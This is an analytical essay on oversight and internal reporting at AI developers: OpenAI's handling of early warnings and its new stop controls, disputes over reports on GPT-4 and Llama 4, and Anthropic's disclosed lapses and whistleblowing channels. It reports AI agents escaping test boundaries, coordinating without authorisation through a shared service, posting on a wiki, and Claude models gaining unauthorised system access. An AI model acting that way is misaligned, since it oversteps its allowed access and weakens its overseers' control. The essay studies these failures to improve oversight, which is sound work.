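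The *Raising Concerns Policy* might not have helped either. When an employee takes a safety concern to OpenAI's Compliance team, the team tries to find out whether the right people are deciding with enough information. It can pass the concern to senior leadership, the Safety Advisory Group or the board's Safety and Security Committee, or it can conclude that the matter is a business decision in which the appropriate people have taken part. The executives already had the information and had made a decision, so Compliance could have closed the case. Colleagues who heard the outcome would then have had reason to lower their own estimate of q, the chance that a report changes anything.

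### Whether the warnings "should" or "could" have worked

What the team saw in May and what the responders learned in June did not reach the leaders who handled the outage in July. The on-call staff on 27 June and the executives who read the emails were warned but did not act. Better reporting would have helped the July leaders but done little for the executives, who already had the information.

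OpenAI wrote in its summary of the findings that early signals "should" have triggered a response, but in the full report it wrote that, with hindsight, some of them "could have triggered an earlier response". By writing "should", OpenAI admits that staff fell short of a standard, not just that a better outcome was possible. "Could" seems fair for the team in May, since the policies left so much to its judgment. "Should" fits better for 27 June, because by then the responders knew that agents in a hacking test had found a way to coordinate and were using a shared service to reach further into the network.

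Even an earlier response might not have prevented the breach. OpenAI responded on 5 July, but agents got out again within three days through a different flaw. To prevent it, someone would probably have had to stop the cybersecurity tests until staff understood what the agents were doing.

Fried and Sabin report that many security experts think basic security controls could have prevented many of these incidents. Kai Chen, a research lead on OpenAI's alignment team, told them that weak controls and unexpectedly fast progress in the models had both contributed. Better controls would have made the warnings less important, but no developer can count on having found every flaw. When a control fails unexpectedly, the company depends on someone noticing and on someone else being willing to stop work.

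### New rules for escalating and stopping

In the August report, OpenAI promised to add a protocol for misaligned behaviour to its AI Safety Incident Response Plan. The protocol will list which behaviour staff must escalate and how to respond at each level of severity. The examples include attempts to get past a boundary and unauthorised coordination between agents, both of which the team saw in May. The list should help most with warnings that staff never pass on, because they will no longer have to decide whether something odd should be reported.

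The protocol will also specify which teams must take part in a response. Such a rule would have had alignment specialists working with the security responders on 5 July, and the specialists might have asked about the message board. The protocol will also state who can pause a test, isolate a system, notify affected outsiders and approve a restart. Assigning these powers would have made someone answerable for the advice of 27 June and the restart of 7 July. It would not have changed the answer given to the two employees, because the executives who gave it already had the power to decide.

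OpenAI has also introduced two 30-minute limits. The first is a target for how soon the monitoring system should notify staff after detecting something worrying. The second applies to the most serious alerts, such as a likely violation of a critical security boundary. If the safety, security and research staff who receive such an alert cannot conclusively establish within 30 minutes that it is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

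The second limit makes stopping the default. In June the run continued because nobody made the case for stopping it. Under the new rule it would have stopped unless staff could show that the alarm was false, and the responders had already shown that it was real. This is the most direct remedy for a warning that arrives and gets no response, provided that the system ranks the alert as serious enough.

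### A second escape in September

An incident in September tested these rules. During training, a research model found a gap in its internet restrictions and contacted an outside chatbot. The monitoring system flagged this within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. The run still continued for about two and a half hours, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work*. Staff had expected it to stop automatically, and when it didn't, there was "confusion around whether it should have been stopped".

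| Alert | First response | When the activity stopped |
|---|---|---|
| 27 June | Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run | On-call staff saw no need to stop the run; agents stayed active until the outage late on 4 July |
| 19 July, 12:03 UTC | Responders investigated | They began stopping runs at 17:37, about five and a half hours later |
| September | A person was reviewing it about 18 minutes after the breach | Staff ended the run by hand about two and a half hours later |

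By September, OpenAI was getting warnings to a person much faster, but that person still did not know what to do with them. The company had a written 30-minute rule, but the run lasted five times that long.

OpenAI responded by pausing training of its most powerful models, its second such pause in three months, according to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*. Training resumed on 1 October with the models cut off from the internet. The first pause, in the summer, had lasted two weeks and covered reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on the latest models meant for release. OpenAI had also put its largest planned training run on hold. Such pauses give staff time to repair a system, but they come after the damage and do not help a worried employee start one.

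In November the company announced Control Room, a central system for stopping research jobs. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) explains how it works. Every job gets an identification number, and the software that runs the model checks with Control Room whether the job may continue. If someone orders a stop, Control Room refuses all further requests from that job, and the model stops producing output within 35 seconds. If Control Room fails, every job stops.

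Control Room shortens the time between deciding to stop a job and stopping it. It would have helped in September, although OpenAI has not said how much of the two and a half hours staff spent deciding. It would not have helped by itself on 27 June, because the on-call staff did not want to stop the run. The more important change is that the automated monitor can order a stop without waiting for a person. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes guidelines from late September in which OpenAI also recommends that an alert automatically pause the affected run, so a person who disagrees has to argue for restarting it.

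### Who can overrule the leaders

Few of these measures constrain executives. Every research job that uses agents now needs an approved safety case, a structured argument that the work is safe enough to go ahead. Having to give reasons before a run begins might have slowed the restart on 7 July. In November, OpenAI wrote only that the Safety Advisory Group "may" review judgments made in the safety reviews between stages of development, so difficult judgments could still be left to the people who want to proceed.

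OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, dated 16 September, gives employees another way to raise concerns. Anyone at the company can flag a suspected case of misalignment to the safety and alignment teams and ask for public disclosure. OpenAI aims to publish the simplest cases within six business days and those that need a minor investigation within twelve. Complex cases take longer, and The Korea Times' *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior* (2026) notes that the Hugging Face breach would have been one.

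The framework came after outside researchers found about 17,000 posts by OpenAI's agents on a dormant German wiki and OpenAI acknowledged that it had not disclosed the episode, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). Before the framework, OpenAI had often waited until it could put several cases into one report, according to ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents*.

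The new route would have given the team somewhere to send its observation in May. An employee whose request for disclosure fails can appeal to senior leadership, but the two employees who wrote the emails would have been appealing to much the same level of the company that had already turned them down.

Some evidence suggests that leaders have since become more willing to accept a delay. In September, OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within scope and authorisation, according to Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* places the decision amid a run of reports about misbehaving agents. Executives find it harder to set aside safety findings when the whole industry is watching, so the decision is weak evidence of what they would do under less scrutiny.

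OpenAI wrote in August that it was still examining the "process and operating practices" that shaped its response to the early signals. By early December it had published several new procedures but apparently no findings from that review. The assessment it arranged with METR and Redwood Research concerned the models' behaviour. It is therefore still unknown whom the team told in May, who accepted the advice of 27 June and who approved the restart. The answers would affect which remedy matters most. A list of what to escalate may be what the team needed if it never wrote its observation down, but if it sent a report that nobody read, the list will mainly add to the reports that the same people leave unread.

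## Disputed reports to superiors on GPT-4 and Llama 4

Before the July breach, some OpenAI staff had information that the company's leaders lacked. Two older disputes involve a more serious charge, that someone misled a superior or the public. One concerns what OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told his directors and his chief technology officer about safety reviews of GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023. The other concerns the test scores that Meta published for its Llama 4 models in April 2025.

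### A test in India without approval

OpenAI and Microsoft, its main investor, reviewed new models through a joint Deployment Safety Board, whose processes dated from 2021. Microsoft said in 2023 that the companies had agreed on capability thresholds that triggered a review before a model's first release or downstream deployment. The review included finding out what the model could do.

In late 2022, Microsoft tested the unreleased GPT-4 on Bing users in India before the safety board had approved it. Two members of the US Congress, Warren and Trahan, noted in a 2024 letter to Altman that Microsoft at first denied this, then reversed itself after a former OpenAI employee spoke out. Because of that reversal, the test is the best-established fact in the dispute. Microsoft's statement that the companies had put GPT-4 through the joint review could also be true, if the review took place after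 the test in India but before the public launch.

OpenAI had reportedly advised against the test, but Microsoft went ahead anyway. The source is a New Yorker investigation by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz, summarised in Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims*. If this is right, the joint board could review a model but had no practical way to stop a partner that already had it.

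The complaint against Altman is that he did not tell OpenAI's board about the incident in India. Tasha McCauley, then a director, was leaving a board meeting when an employee asked whether she knew about "the breach". Altman had briefed the directors for many hours without mentioning it, according to a passage of the New Yorker article reproduced in thezvi's *OpenAI #16*. (The model is an early version of ChatGPT in that passage, but GPT-4 in other accounts.) Jacob Hilton, then a researcher at OpenAI, told the magazine that the episode was "kind of completely ignored".

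Altman may not have been concealing the test; he may have seen it as Microsoft's breach, or as too minor to report to the directors. OpenAI published no safety framework until December 2023, so outsiders cannot check whether any rule obliged him to report it. But the directors could not judge whether the safety board worked if nobody told them when a partner ignored it, and they learned of this case only because one employee happened to speak up.

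### What the directors heard about GPT-4

OpenAI's directors ran a non-profit that controlled the company's business. This structure was meant to resist investor pressure, and it depended on managers keeping the board informed. According to Piedmont Exedra, McCauley made this point in testimony for the 2026 trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, and said the directors came to have "real doubts" about whether they could trust what Altman told them.

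Helen Toner, another director, testified that she learned of the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022 from screenshots on Twitter. She was not surprised, because she was used to the board knowing little. Robertson, Lopatto and Field (2026), who covered the trial for The Verge, also report that Shivon Zilis, a former director with close ties to Musk, testified that the entire board had voiced "extreme concern" about the launch. Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, who joined the board after the crisis of 2023, had already replied to this complaint in The Economist in 2024, writing that ChatGPT was a research project built on GPT-3.5, a model that had been available for more than eight months. On that view, there was no new capability to report. This is a reasonable answer about the model, but it does not explain why a board responsible for the company's mission should learn of a public launch from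 Twitter.

Keach Hagey reported in The Wall Street Journal in March 2025 that Altman told the directors in the winter of 2022 that the joint safety board had approved three contentious enhancements to GPT-4. Toner asked for evidence and found that the safety board had approved only one. She had made a more general complaint on a podcast in May 2024, saying that Altman had repeatedly given the directors inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes.

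OpenAI replied to the podcast that it was disappointed Toner kept returning to these issues. It cited an outside review that found the previous board had not dismissed Altman over concerns about product safety or the pace of development, according to Fortune (2024). This reply concerns the motive for the dismissal and does not establish whether Altman's statements about approvals were accurate.

Toner's own testimony suggests one innocent explanation. She said the safety board's methods became "somewhat less slapdash" over time, so they were presumably quite slapdash in 2022, and a chief executive could honestly lose track of what it had approved. Even so, he would have been wrong about two of the three features. Toner's request for documents took little effort and settled the question, and without it the directors would have relied on his answer.

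### Did GPT-4 Turbo need a review?

GPT-4 Turbo was a faster and cheaper version of GPT-4 that OpenAI announced in November 2023. The companies had already reviewed GPT-4, so it was fair to ask whether the update needed a new review. The dispute is about how Altman answered that question.

Mira Murati said in a sworn deposition that Altman had told her, when she was chief technology officer, that OpenAI's legal team had cleared a new model to skip the safety board. *Under Threat of Perjury* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) recounts that she answered "no" when asked whether he was telling the truth. Hagey had already reported what Altman told Murati, adding that when she checked with the company's top lawyer, he denied having said it.

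The directors heard about this from Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist and a fellow director. He wrote a 52-page memo against Altman at the independent directors' request, with a section headed "Lying to Mira About Jason's Opinion About the DSB". Jason is Jason Kwon, the lawyer in question, and the DSB is the safety board. OpenAI's lawyer questioned Sutskever about that section in October 2025. According to the *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*, every screenshot in the section came from Murati. Sutskever had not spoken to Kwon, and he did not know whether GPT-4 Turbo had gone through the safety board or whether Altman had wanted it to. "In hindsight, I realize that I didn't know it," he said. But he had learned nothing since that changed his view of the episode.

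The memo therefore adds almost nothing to Murati's account, and treating Murati, Sutskever and the directors as separate witnesses would count her account several times. Her account is still strong evidence because she was a party to the conversation and testified under oath. She now runs a rival company, but she also said that her issues with Altman were about management and that she had supported his return, which someone hostile to him would be unlikely to volunteer. Her testimony is better evidence of what Altman told her than of whether he lied, because he might have misunderstood the lawyer.

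Under cross-examination at the trial, Altman denied having fostered a "toxic culture of lying" and said he was honest and trustworthy, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). His lawyers called the questioning "a parade of unsubstantiated allegations", Tech Brew reports. Both replies were general, and neither addressed the conversation about Turbo.

Musk's lawyers alleged that Altman had released the model without a safety review and had falsely said that none was needed. David Schizer, an expert on non-profit governance whom they were paying $1,500 an hour, told them that if this were true, a board could not accept such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe. His answer is not evidence that the allegations are true, but the principle is sound. If a good outcome excused a skipped review, executives would learn to skip reviews whenever they expected a model to pass, which is when an unexpected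 result is most useful.

### Enforcing a rule against its author

An evaluator who breaks a reporting policy answers to a manager, but a chief executive who does so answers only to the board. OpenAI's directors had trouble at every stage of exercising their authority over the chief executive.

They first needed a majority of the board, which included Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president, even though it was supposed to oversee them both. Sutskever testified that he had considered removing Altman for at least a year but did not think it feasible until several directors had left and most of those remaining were "not obviously friendly with Sam".

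The directors also needed evidence, and most of the people who had it reported to Altman. Sutskever kept the memo from Altman because he expected that if Altman learned of the directors' discussions, he would "find a way to make them disappear". He sent it as a disappearing email because he feared leaks, and every interview with a witness would have put that secrecy at risk. But Sutskever said he did not approach the people named in the memo because it had not occurred to him. He also did not recall other directors discussing whether to approach them. The board therefore acted on evidence that nobody had checked, and Sutskever later called the process rushed and the board inexperienced.

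On 17 November 2023 the directors dismissed Altman, saying he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board". They gave no examples. Most of the staff threatened to leave, and the executives told the directors that OpenAI would be destroyed unless Altman returned. Murati, whom the board had made interim chief executive, thought the company was at "catastrophic risk of falling apart" and blamed the directors for a process nobody could trust, according to Financial Express' *‘My concern with Sam was…’*. Within a week Altman had returned, and Toner, McCauley and Sutskever were leaving the board.

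The directors had the legal power to enforce candour, but their heaviest sanction, dismissal, threatened to destroy the organisation they were protecting. A chief executive who knows this has little reason to fear dismissal. Smaller measures would have been easier to carry out. The directors could have required the safety board to send them every decision directly, or made Altman correct his statement about GPT-4's features in writing. Sutskever waited a year, which suggests that he, at least, considered only removal.

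Microsoft was even harder to discipline. It shared control of the safety board, supplied OpenAI's computing power and had gone ahead in India against OpenAI's reported advice. During the crisis, its chief executive, Satya Nadella, spoke with the directors and kept in close touch with Murati, who called him a "voice of reason". Microsoft therefore had more influence over the outcome than the directors who objected to its bypassing the safety board.

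### The outside review of 2024

As part of the settlement, a committee of Taylor and Summers hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. The summary OpenAI published in March 2024 attributed the dismissal to a breakdown of trust between the old board and Altman. It concluded that the directors had acted within their discretion but that Altman's conduct did not require his removal.

Both sides can quote this, and OpenAI does so to argue that safety was not the issue. But several of the episodes that damaged the directors' trust involved safety reviews, and the TechCrunch article *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* counts the India test among the red flags that led to the dismissal. The directors could believe that GPT-4 was safe enough and still refuse to work with a chief executive whose account of its approvals they had to check.

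OpenAI released only a summary of the review, which does not settle what Altman said about GPT-4's features or about Turbo. Altman told The New Yorker he believed that every director who joined after his return had received an oral briefing on the findings. A person with direct knowledge called that "an absolute, outright lie", in the passage thezvi quotes. Zilis testified that her greatest worry in the affair was the firm's failure to tell the public what had really happened. Sutskever, whom the investigators interviewed, said he was too removed to judge their work. A detailed public report could have given the new board an agreed record. Without one, the same allegations went before a jury two years later, supported largely by people's memories.

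### What OpenAI and Microsoft have changed

In December 2023, a month after the crisis, OpenAI announced its Safety Advisory Group. ETV Bharat reported that the group would send its reports to management and the board "concurrently", and that the board could reverse management's decisions. This directly addressed what had gone wrong in 2022, because a chief executive cannot misstate an approval to directors who are reading the same report. The 2025 version of the framework does not promise the directors every result, which removes the safeguard's main strength.

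The rule on updated models is now clearer. According to CyberScoop, the 2025 framework applies to any new or updated deployment with a "plausible chance" of reaching a capability threshold that an existing Safeguards Report does not address. Someone still has to judge what is plausible, so executives could disagree again about a model like Turbo. But they would have to apply a written test of its capabilities rather than rely on a remark attributed to a lawyer.

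Altman left the board's Safety and Security Committee in September 2024, and OpenAI said the committee could delay a launch until it was satisfied about safety. OpenAI also set up an anonymous hotline, which gives an employee who knows of something like the India test a better option than approaching a director who is leaving a meeting.

Microsoft published its own Frontier Governance Framework in February 2025, with capability thresholds and documented assessments. Senior Microsoft executives, or people they designate, make the final decision on deployment. A team that wanted to repeat the India test would now need an exception to one of Microsoft's own rules, though the company's leaders would again be the ones who could grant it.

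### Llama 4's two versions

Meta released Llama 4 on 5 April 2025 and advertised that one of the models, Maverick, ranked second on LMArena, a public leaderboard where people compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. But Meta had submitted an experimental version tuned for conversation, not the version it released for download. The downloadable version ranked 32nd when LMArena later tested it.

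Meta had disclosed the difference in a note to its announcement saying that the tested version was "optimized for conversationality". LMArena responded that Meta should have made this clearer and that Meta's interpretation of the leaderboard's policy did not match what LMArena expected. Like an alarming result reported in an appendix, the note technically disclosed the information but left most readers with the wrong idea.

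Users also accused Meta of training the models on the test questions, which would have made the scores meaningless. Ahmad Al-Dahle, who led generative AI at Meta, denied this and said Meta would never do it. According to Particle.news' *Yann LeCun Says Meta "Fudged" Llama 4 Benchmarks*, he attributed the uneven quality people saw to differences between the cloud services running the models.

In January 2026 Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, told the Financial Times that the team had "fudged" the results "a little bit". It had used different models for different benchmarks to get better scores, according to Slashdot's *'Results Were Fudged'*. This does not contradict Al-Dahle's denial, although some headlines present it as confirming everything critics had alleged. LeCun described choosing the best version for each test, which differs from training on the answers. He had worked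 at Meta for more than a decade, so he was well placed to know, but he ran a separate research group and was leaving to found a company after Meta had put him under a new manager he considered inexperienced.

According to The Decoder, LeCun also said that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, "basically lost confidence in everyone who was involved" and sidelined the whole generative AI organisation. This could mean that staff had misled Zuckerberg about how good the models were, but he could equally have known how they obtained the scores and been angry about the poor reception. LeCun's quoted remarks do not show which is true, so the case is good evidence of a misleading report to the public but only suggestive evidence of one to a superior.

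### Why one deadline pushes scores in opposite directions

If a policy requires staff to report a model's capabilities accurately, overstating its performance breaks the policy just as hiding a danger does. Under OpenAI's framework, for example, the use of a specially tuned version would surely count as an observation that affects how to interpret a result. Someone who omitted it would be in breach even if every number in the report was correct.

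A team under pressure to launch has reason to make both errors. A high score on an ordinary benchmark helps justify the launch, while a high score on a hacking or biology test can delay it. Staff can get the scores they want without inventing results, because they decide how many times to try.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), by Singh and colleagues, counted 27 versions that Meta tested privately on LMArena before releasing Llama 4. LMArena disputed parts of the study. If 27 versions are equally good and random error gives each score a standard deviation of about 10 points, the highest score will on average be about 20 points above the versions' true level. A company that publishes only that score overstates its model's performance, even if it hasn't altered any results.

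The convenient choice when testing for dangerous capabilities is to try less. Suppose a model can break into a test server in 5% of attempts. It has a 95% chance of failing if an evaluator lets it try once, but a 92% chance of succeeding at least once in 50 attempts (1 − 0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 0.92). An evaluator who sees it fail on a single attempt can truthfully write that the model failed the test, even though an attacker could make 50 attempts in an afternoon.

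The same habits can therefore lead staff to publish, in the same week, a marketing page that overstates a model's abilities and a safety report that understates its risks. Another danger arises when versions of the model differ, as they did with Maverick. If staff run the safety tests on one version and the company releases another, the safety report may be accurate but describe a model that nobody outside the company will use.

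Incentives can lead staff to overstate a model's capabilities as well as understate them. A developer that wants to impress governments or security firms may gain from announcing that its model is very good at hacking, and a safety team may gain influence from an alarming result. The incentive depends on whether a score speeds up or slows down what the people reporting it want to do. A company can reduce both errors by deciding, before anyone sees a score, which version to test, how many attempts to allow and which results to publish.

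### Meta after Llama 4

Zuckerberg imposed lasting consequences, which OpenAI's directors had been unable to do. Meta invested about $15 billion in the data company Scale AI and put its founder, Alexandr Wang, in charge of Meta's AI work, according to Small (2026) in *Ex-Meta AI Chief Slams New Boss as 'Young' and 'Inexperienced'*. Wang also became LeCun's manager. Zuckerberg controls most of Meta's shareholder votes, so nobody inside the company could have reversed these changes or held him to account for his own part in what happened.

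According to Windows Central, LeCun blamed the failure of Llama 4 on Zuckerberg's pressure to develop AI faster. If LeCun is right, Zuckerberg punished the team after giving it much of its reason to make the results look better than they were.

Staff who believe Zuckerberg sidelined the group for misleading scores have a reason to report honestly in future, but if they believe he did it because the model was weak, the next team with a weak model has even more reason to hide it. Staff can't easily tell which it was, because sidelining a whole organisation affects those who chose the flattering version and any colleague who objected equally. The clearest new rule came from outside Meta, when LMArena tightened its policies for the companies that submit models.

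## Internal reporting channels at Anthropic and other developers

A member of Meta's AI team who objected to the Llama 4 scores would have needed to tell someone other than the managers responsible for those scores. Developers set up internal channels for such cases. Anthropic's is the most useful to study because the company has published its rules for reporting breaches of its safety framework and has disclosed many of its own lapses.

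### What happens to a report at Anthropic

Around the end of 2025, Anthropic published a noncompliance reporting policy, which covers suspected breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy, such as evaluators skipping a required test. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a non-profit that supports people who raise concerns from inside AI companies, noted in its first review that this is not a complete whistleblowing policy, because Anthropic handles breaches of the law and other misconduct under separate rules that it had not yet published. An employee who discovered fraud would use those separate rules.

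Anthropic wrote the policy for its employees and board members, but AIWI thinks research partners and organisations that evaluate Anthropic's models can probably use it too. People can give their names or report anonymously through NAVEX, a commercial hotline service.

Anthropic promises staff that they can take a complaint to the Responsible Scaling Officer or to at least one executive who does not report to that officer. If the complaint is about the officer's own conduct, at least one recipient must be a board member.

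Staff need the choice because the officer's duties can conflict. The officer carries out the policy, interprets it, approves model deployments, and receives complaints that someone has broken the policy. An employee who thinks a launch broke the rules may therefore be complaining about something the officer approved. The Responsible Scaling Policy does not include a similar promise that complaints about the chief executive, who shares the final decision on each Risk Report, will go to the board.

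Anthropic commits to investigating reports promptly, taking proportionate corrective action if it substantiates a report, and documenting each report and its findings. The policy sets no deadline. If a substantiated report involves a material safety risk, the company must promptly notify the board and may tell the public. The board's quarterly updates include unsubstantiated reports, so directors might notice if several people complain about the same team.

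Anthropic promises to protect staff who make reports from retaliation. It also shares each unredacted Risk Report with at least 200 employees, who can compare it with what they have seen. About once a year, an outside reviewer checks whether the company followed its main procedures. The reviewer could confirm that a Risk Report reached the board on time, but would not judge whether the report's conclusions were right.

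### The lapses of 2024

In October 2024, Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy and listed four ways in which it had fallen short:

- It completed its most recent evaluations three days after the three-month deadline.
- It replaced the specified tests of a model's autonomy without updating the policy, which one reading of an ambiguous clause required.
- Some evaluations lacked basic elicitation techniques, the methods evaluators use to draw out a model's full ability. Examples are prompting the model to reason step by step and taking the best of several attempts.
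- In one domain, evaluators had not designed the tests to establish a required safety margin, which was meant to cover a sixfold scale-up of the model.

The late evaluations seem trivial. Anthropic said its teams used the extra days to improve their elicitation, and a rushed test would probably have been worse than a late one. The weak elicitation is more serious, because it tends to make a model look less capable than it is. Staff disclosed the missing techniques to executives in the internal Capability Report, and Anthropic considered the risk of a large underestimate low, though it could not be sure without running a stronger test.

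Anthropic began tracking the elicitation gaps systematically. It dealt with the other three lapses mainly by changing the policy, lengthening the interval to six months, resolving the ambiguity, and acknowledging that its methods could not yet give confident predictions about the margin. Each change had a sensible reason, as did each of NASA's decisions to accept a little more damage to the O-rings.

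### What Anthropic found later

Anthropic's public log for 2025 lists two revisions of the policy and no lapses, although one of the largest lapses the company has since disclosed was under way for most of that year.

The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) describes a disclosure in Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report. From May 2025 to April 2026, the filters that stop Claude models from helping with biological weapons did not run on the platforms Anthropic uses to collect human feedback. About 50,000 people had access, vetted by outside vendors, many of which had weak screening. They generated around 133 million exchanges. A setting meant for internal use had switched off both the filters and the logging, so the traffic never reached reviewers.

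Anthropic later used a model to search every message people had sent during those months. It flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk, of which 757 came from Anthropic's own teams. All but 62 of the rest came from deliberate attempts to test the safeguards. Staff read the 62 and 30 of the others chosen at random, and found no clearly concerning misuse. Anthropic concluded that the gap was very unlikely to have raised real-world risk, but that similar problems it does not know about are now more likely.

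The gap also made Anthropic's February 2026 report wrong. In it, Anthropic rated the risk from its models as very low without considering these platforms, and it has since raised the rating to low. Nothing in The Next Web's account suggests concealment. Staff could have followed every step of the procedure and still made this error, because the information they needed was not in the logs.

The other lapses disclosed in 2026 vary in seriousness:

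- A few contractors exploited a flaw to obtain an access key and used models outside their assigned work. For about two weeks these included Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models, without its biological filters. Anthropic closed the gap within a day of confirming an outside tip.
- While developing Mythos Preview, Anthropic found errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security processes. It did not think they posed a significant risk at that model's level of ability, but wrote that such rigour "would be insufficient for more capable future models".
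- Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. An outside company's test environment had a configuration error that let the models reach the internet.

According to thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, Anthropic noticed those three incidents only during a large retrospective review after the events at OpenAI. The commentary also lists other failures from the August report. Anthropic had applied grading pressure to models' written reasoning, which could teach models to hide their reasoning. It had also trained a model directly on misaligned behaviour during a production run and let unmonitored agents use sensitive resources.

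Anthropic learned about the contractors' key from an outside tip, and found the 2024 lapses and the three break-ins through its own reviews. None of these accounts mentions a noncompliance report from an employee. Employees may have used the channel for other problems or raised these ones informally, but the disclosures are weaker evidence that the hotline works than that Anthropic looks for its own mistakes.

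Outsiders have also accused Anthropic of a breach. *Anthropic did not publish a “risk discussion” of Mythos* argues that the company should have published its analysis when launch partners first received the model, weeks before the public announcement. Whether this was a breach depends on what counts as a "public release", which the critic says Anthropic does not define. If an employee filed the same complaint, the Responsible Scaling Officer would have the power to decide what the phrase meant.

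For the August report, Anthropic gave a copy of its Mythos 5 model access to internal messages, documents and code, and asked it whether the draft misrepresented or omitted anything. The model's review described one section as "more reassuring than the full record supports" and criticized Anthropic for entirely redacting an important incident. It also revealed that senior staff had disagreed about raising the risk rating. Anthropic published the criticisms and called them fair. A model cannot lose a promotion, so it lacks the evaluator's main reason for staying silent, but this one was reviewing its own developer's assessment of Claude models.

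### Channels at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, asked AI developers about their whistleblowing policies for the winter 2025 edition of its AI Safety Index, which grades companies on safety. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI answered, but the published responses include none from Meta. The table combines these answers with AIWI's reviews and Anthropic's current policy.

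| Developer | Published rules | Covers breaches of the safety framework | Board member can receive reports | Anonymous reporting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Noncompliance policy | Yes | Yes, if the report concerns the Responsible Scaling Officer | Technical protection and a confidentiality promise |
| OpenAI | Full policy | Yes | Yes | Technical protection and a confidentiality promise |
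| Google DeepMind | Google's code of conduct | Yes | Yes | Technical protection |
| xAI | None | No | No | Allowed, with no technical measures specified |
| Meta | None | No answer | No answer | No answer |

These descriptions come mostly from the companies themselves. All four companies that answered chose the strongest option on independence, under which the people who handle reports can investigate senior management and hire outside experts without approval. Only an actual investigation of an executive would test that claim.

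xAI described by far the weakest channel. It covered only violations of laws and regulations, and reports went to a manager, the legal department, human resources or a public authority. If an xAI engineer found that colleagues had skipped a safety test that no law required, the policy would not have covered the complaint.

OpenAI's policy covered breaches of its framework and pressure to suppress safety concerns. Unlike Anthropic and Google DeepMind, OpenAI did not tick the option for misleading outsiders about what a model can do, the complaint critics made about Llama 4.

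Google DeepMind made the most detailed promises. Its policy commits it to acknowledging a report within 7 days, giving an update within 30 and reaching an outcome within 90. If it misses a deadline, the reporter may go to senior leaders or a regulator. These answers fill a gap in its Frontier Safety Framework, but outsiders cannot read the internal policies behind them.

OpenAI had no timelines when it answered, but under a new 13-page policy it promises to acknowledge reports within two business days and give an update within 30 days. It also checks on the reporter 30 to 45 days after closing a case of retaliation, discrimination or harassment. AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) calls the new policy the most comprehensive at any frontier developer. AIWI had made 13 recommendations on the old policy and found that OpenAI had at least partly adopted eight. The new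 policy still offered no appeal for someone who disagrees with the outcome and no separate procedure for complaints about senior leaders.

Meta has disclosed that it has a whistleblowing policy but has not published it, according to AIWI's *AI Companies*. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* reports that Meta did not respond when asked whether it would publish the policy. Meta has also enforced an arbitration clause that bars Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former director of public policy, from promoting her book about the company. That dispute was about a public disclosure, but employees will probably consider it when deciding whether to trust an internal channel.

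No major AI company publishes figures on how many reports it receives or what happens to the people who make them. By contrast, 54% of the 70 Dutch firms in a study cited by AIWI publish whistleblowing statistics. When AIWI campaigned for AI companies to be more open, one of them sent it a cease-and-desist letter. AIWI's founder, Karl Koch, declined to tell Transformer which company it was.

### What staff know about their channels

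AIWI interviewed current and former employees and contractors of frontier developers and found that "a large share" did not know about or understand their company's internal whistleblowing system. Some suspected that a report would achieve nothing, or that the channel was a trap. AIWI's campaign page doesn't give the number of interviewees or any percentages, and people who agree to speak to a whistleblowing charity may be unusually distrustful. The findings show that these problems exist at some companies, but not how common they are.

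One respondent felt uncomfortable even asking about the procedures. Another expected "subtle, indirect consequences rather than overt retaliation like termination", which are much harder to prove than a dismissal. At least one former insider said that managers automatically learned who had taken part in training on internal whistleblowing. An employee there can attract suspicion by attending the training, before she has reported anything.

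### Ten insiders and some false entries

NAVEX can remove a name from a report, but the details may still identify its author. If a report describes a log entry that only three people saw, the manager can narrow the author down to those three. She may also know that two of them supported the launch, which would suggest that the third wrote the report.

Chassang and Padró i Miquel modelled this problem in *Crime, Intimidation, and Whistleblowing* (2019). A principal wants to know whether an agent is misbehaving and relies on a monitor who can see what the agent does. The agent threatens to punish the monitor if the principal intervenes. If the principal intervenes only after a report, any intervention proves that the monitor spoke. The monitor therefore stays silent, and the principal may take the silence as a sign that the agent is behaving well.

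Chassang and Padró i Miquel propose that the principal sometimes intervene without a report. The principal intervenes with probability σ₁ after a report and σ₀ without one, and how much the agent learns from an intervention depends on the ratio σ₁/σ₀. If σ₁ is 0.8 and σ₀ is 0.2, an intervention multiplies the odds that the monitor reported by four. If σ₁ is 0.4 and σ₀ is still 0.2, it only doubles them. They recommend first keeping the ratio low enough that people start to report, then raising both probabilities in proportion. This strengthens enforcement without letting the agent learn more from each intervention.

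A company can create similar cover by adding false entries to its list of complaints. Suppose ten evaluators work on the same model, and the compliance team asks each of them whether anyone has pressed them to change a result. The software records every "yes" and changes each "no" to "yes" with a probability of 20%, and everyone knows this. The manager thinks beforehand that each evaluator has a 10% chance of complaining, and later gets hold of the list.

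Without the false entries, everyone on the list would certainly have complained. With them, the chance that a listed person really did so is

0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2) ≈ 0.36

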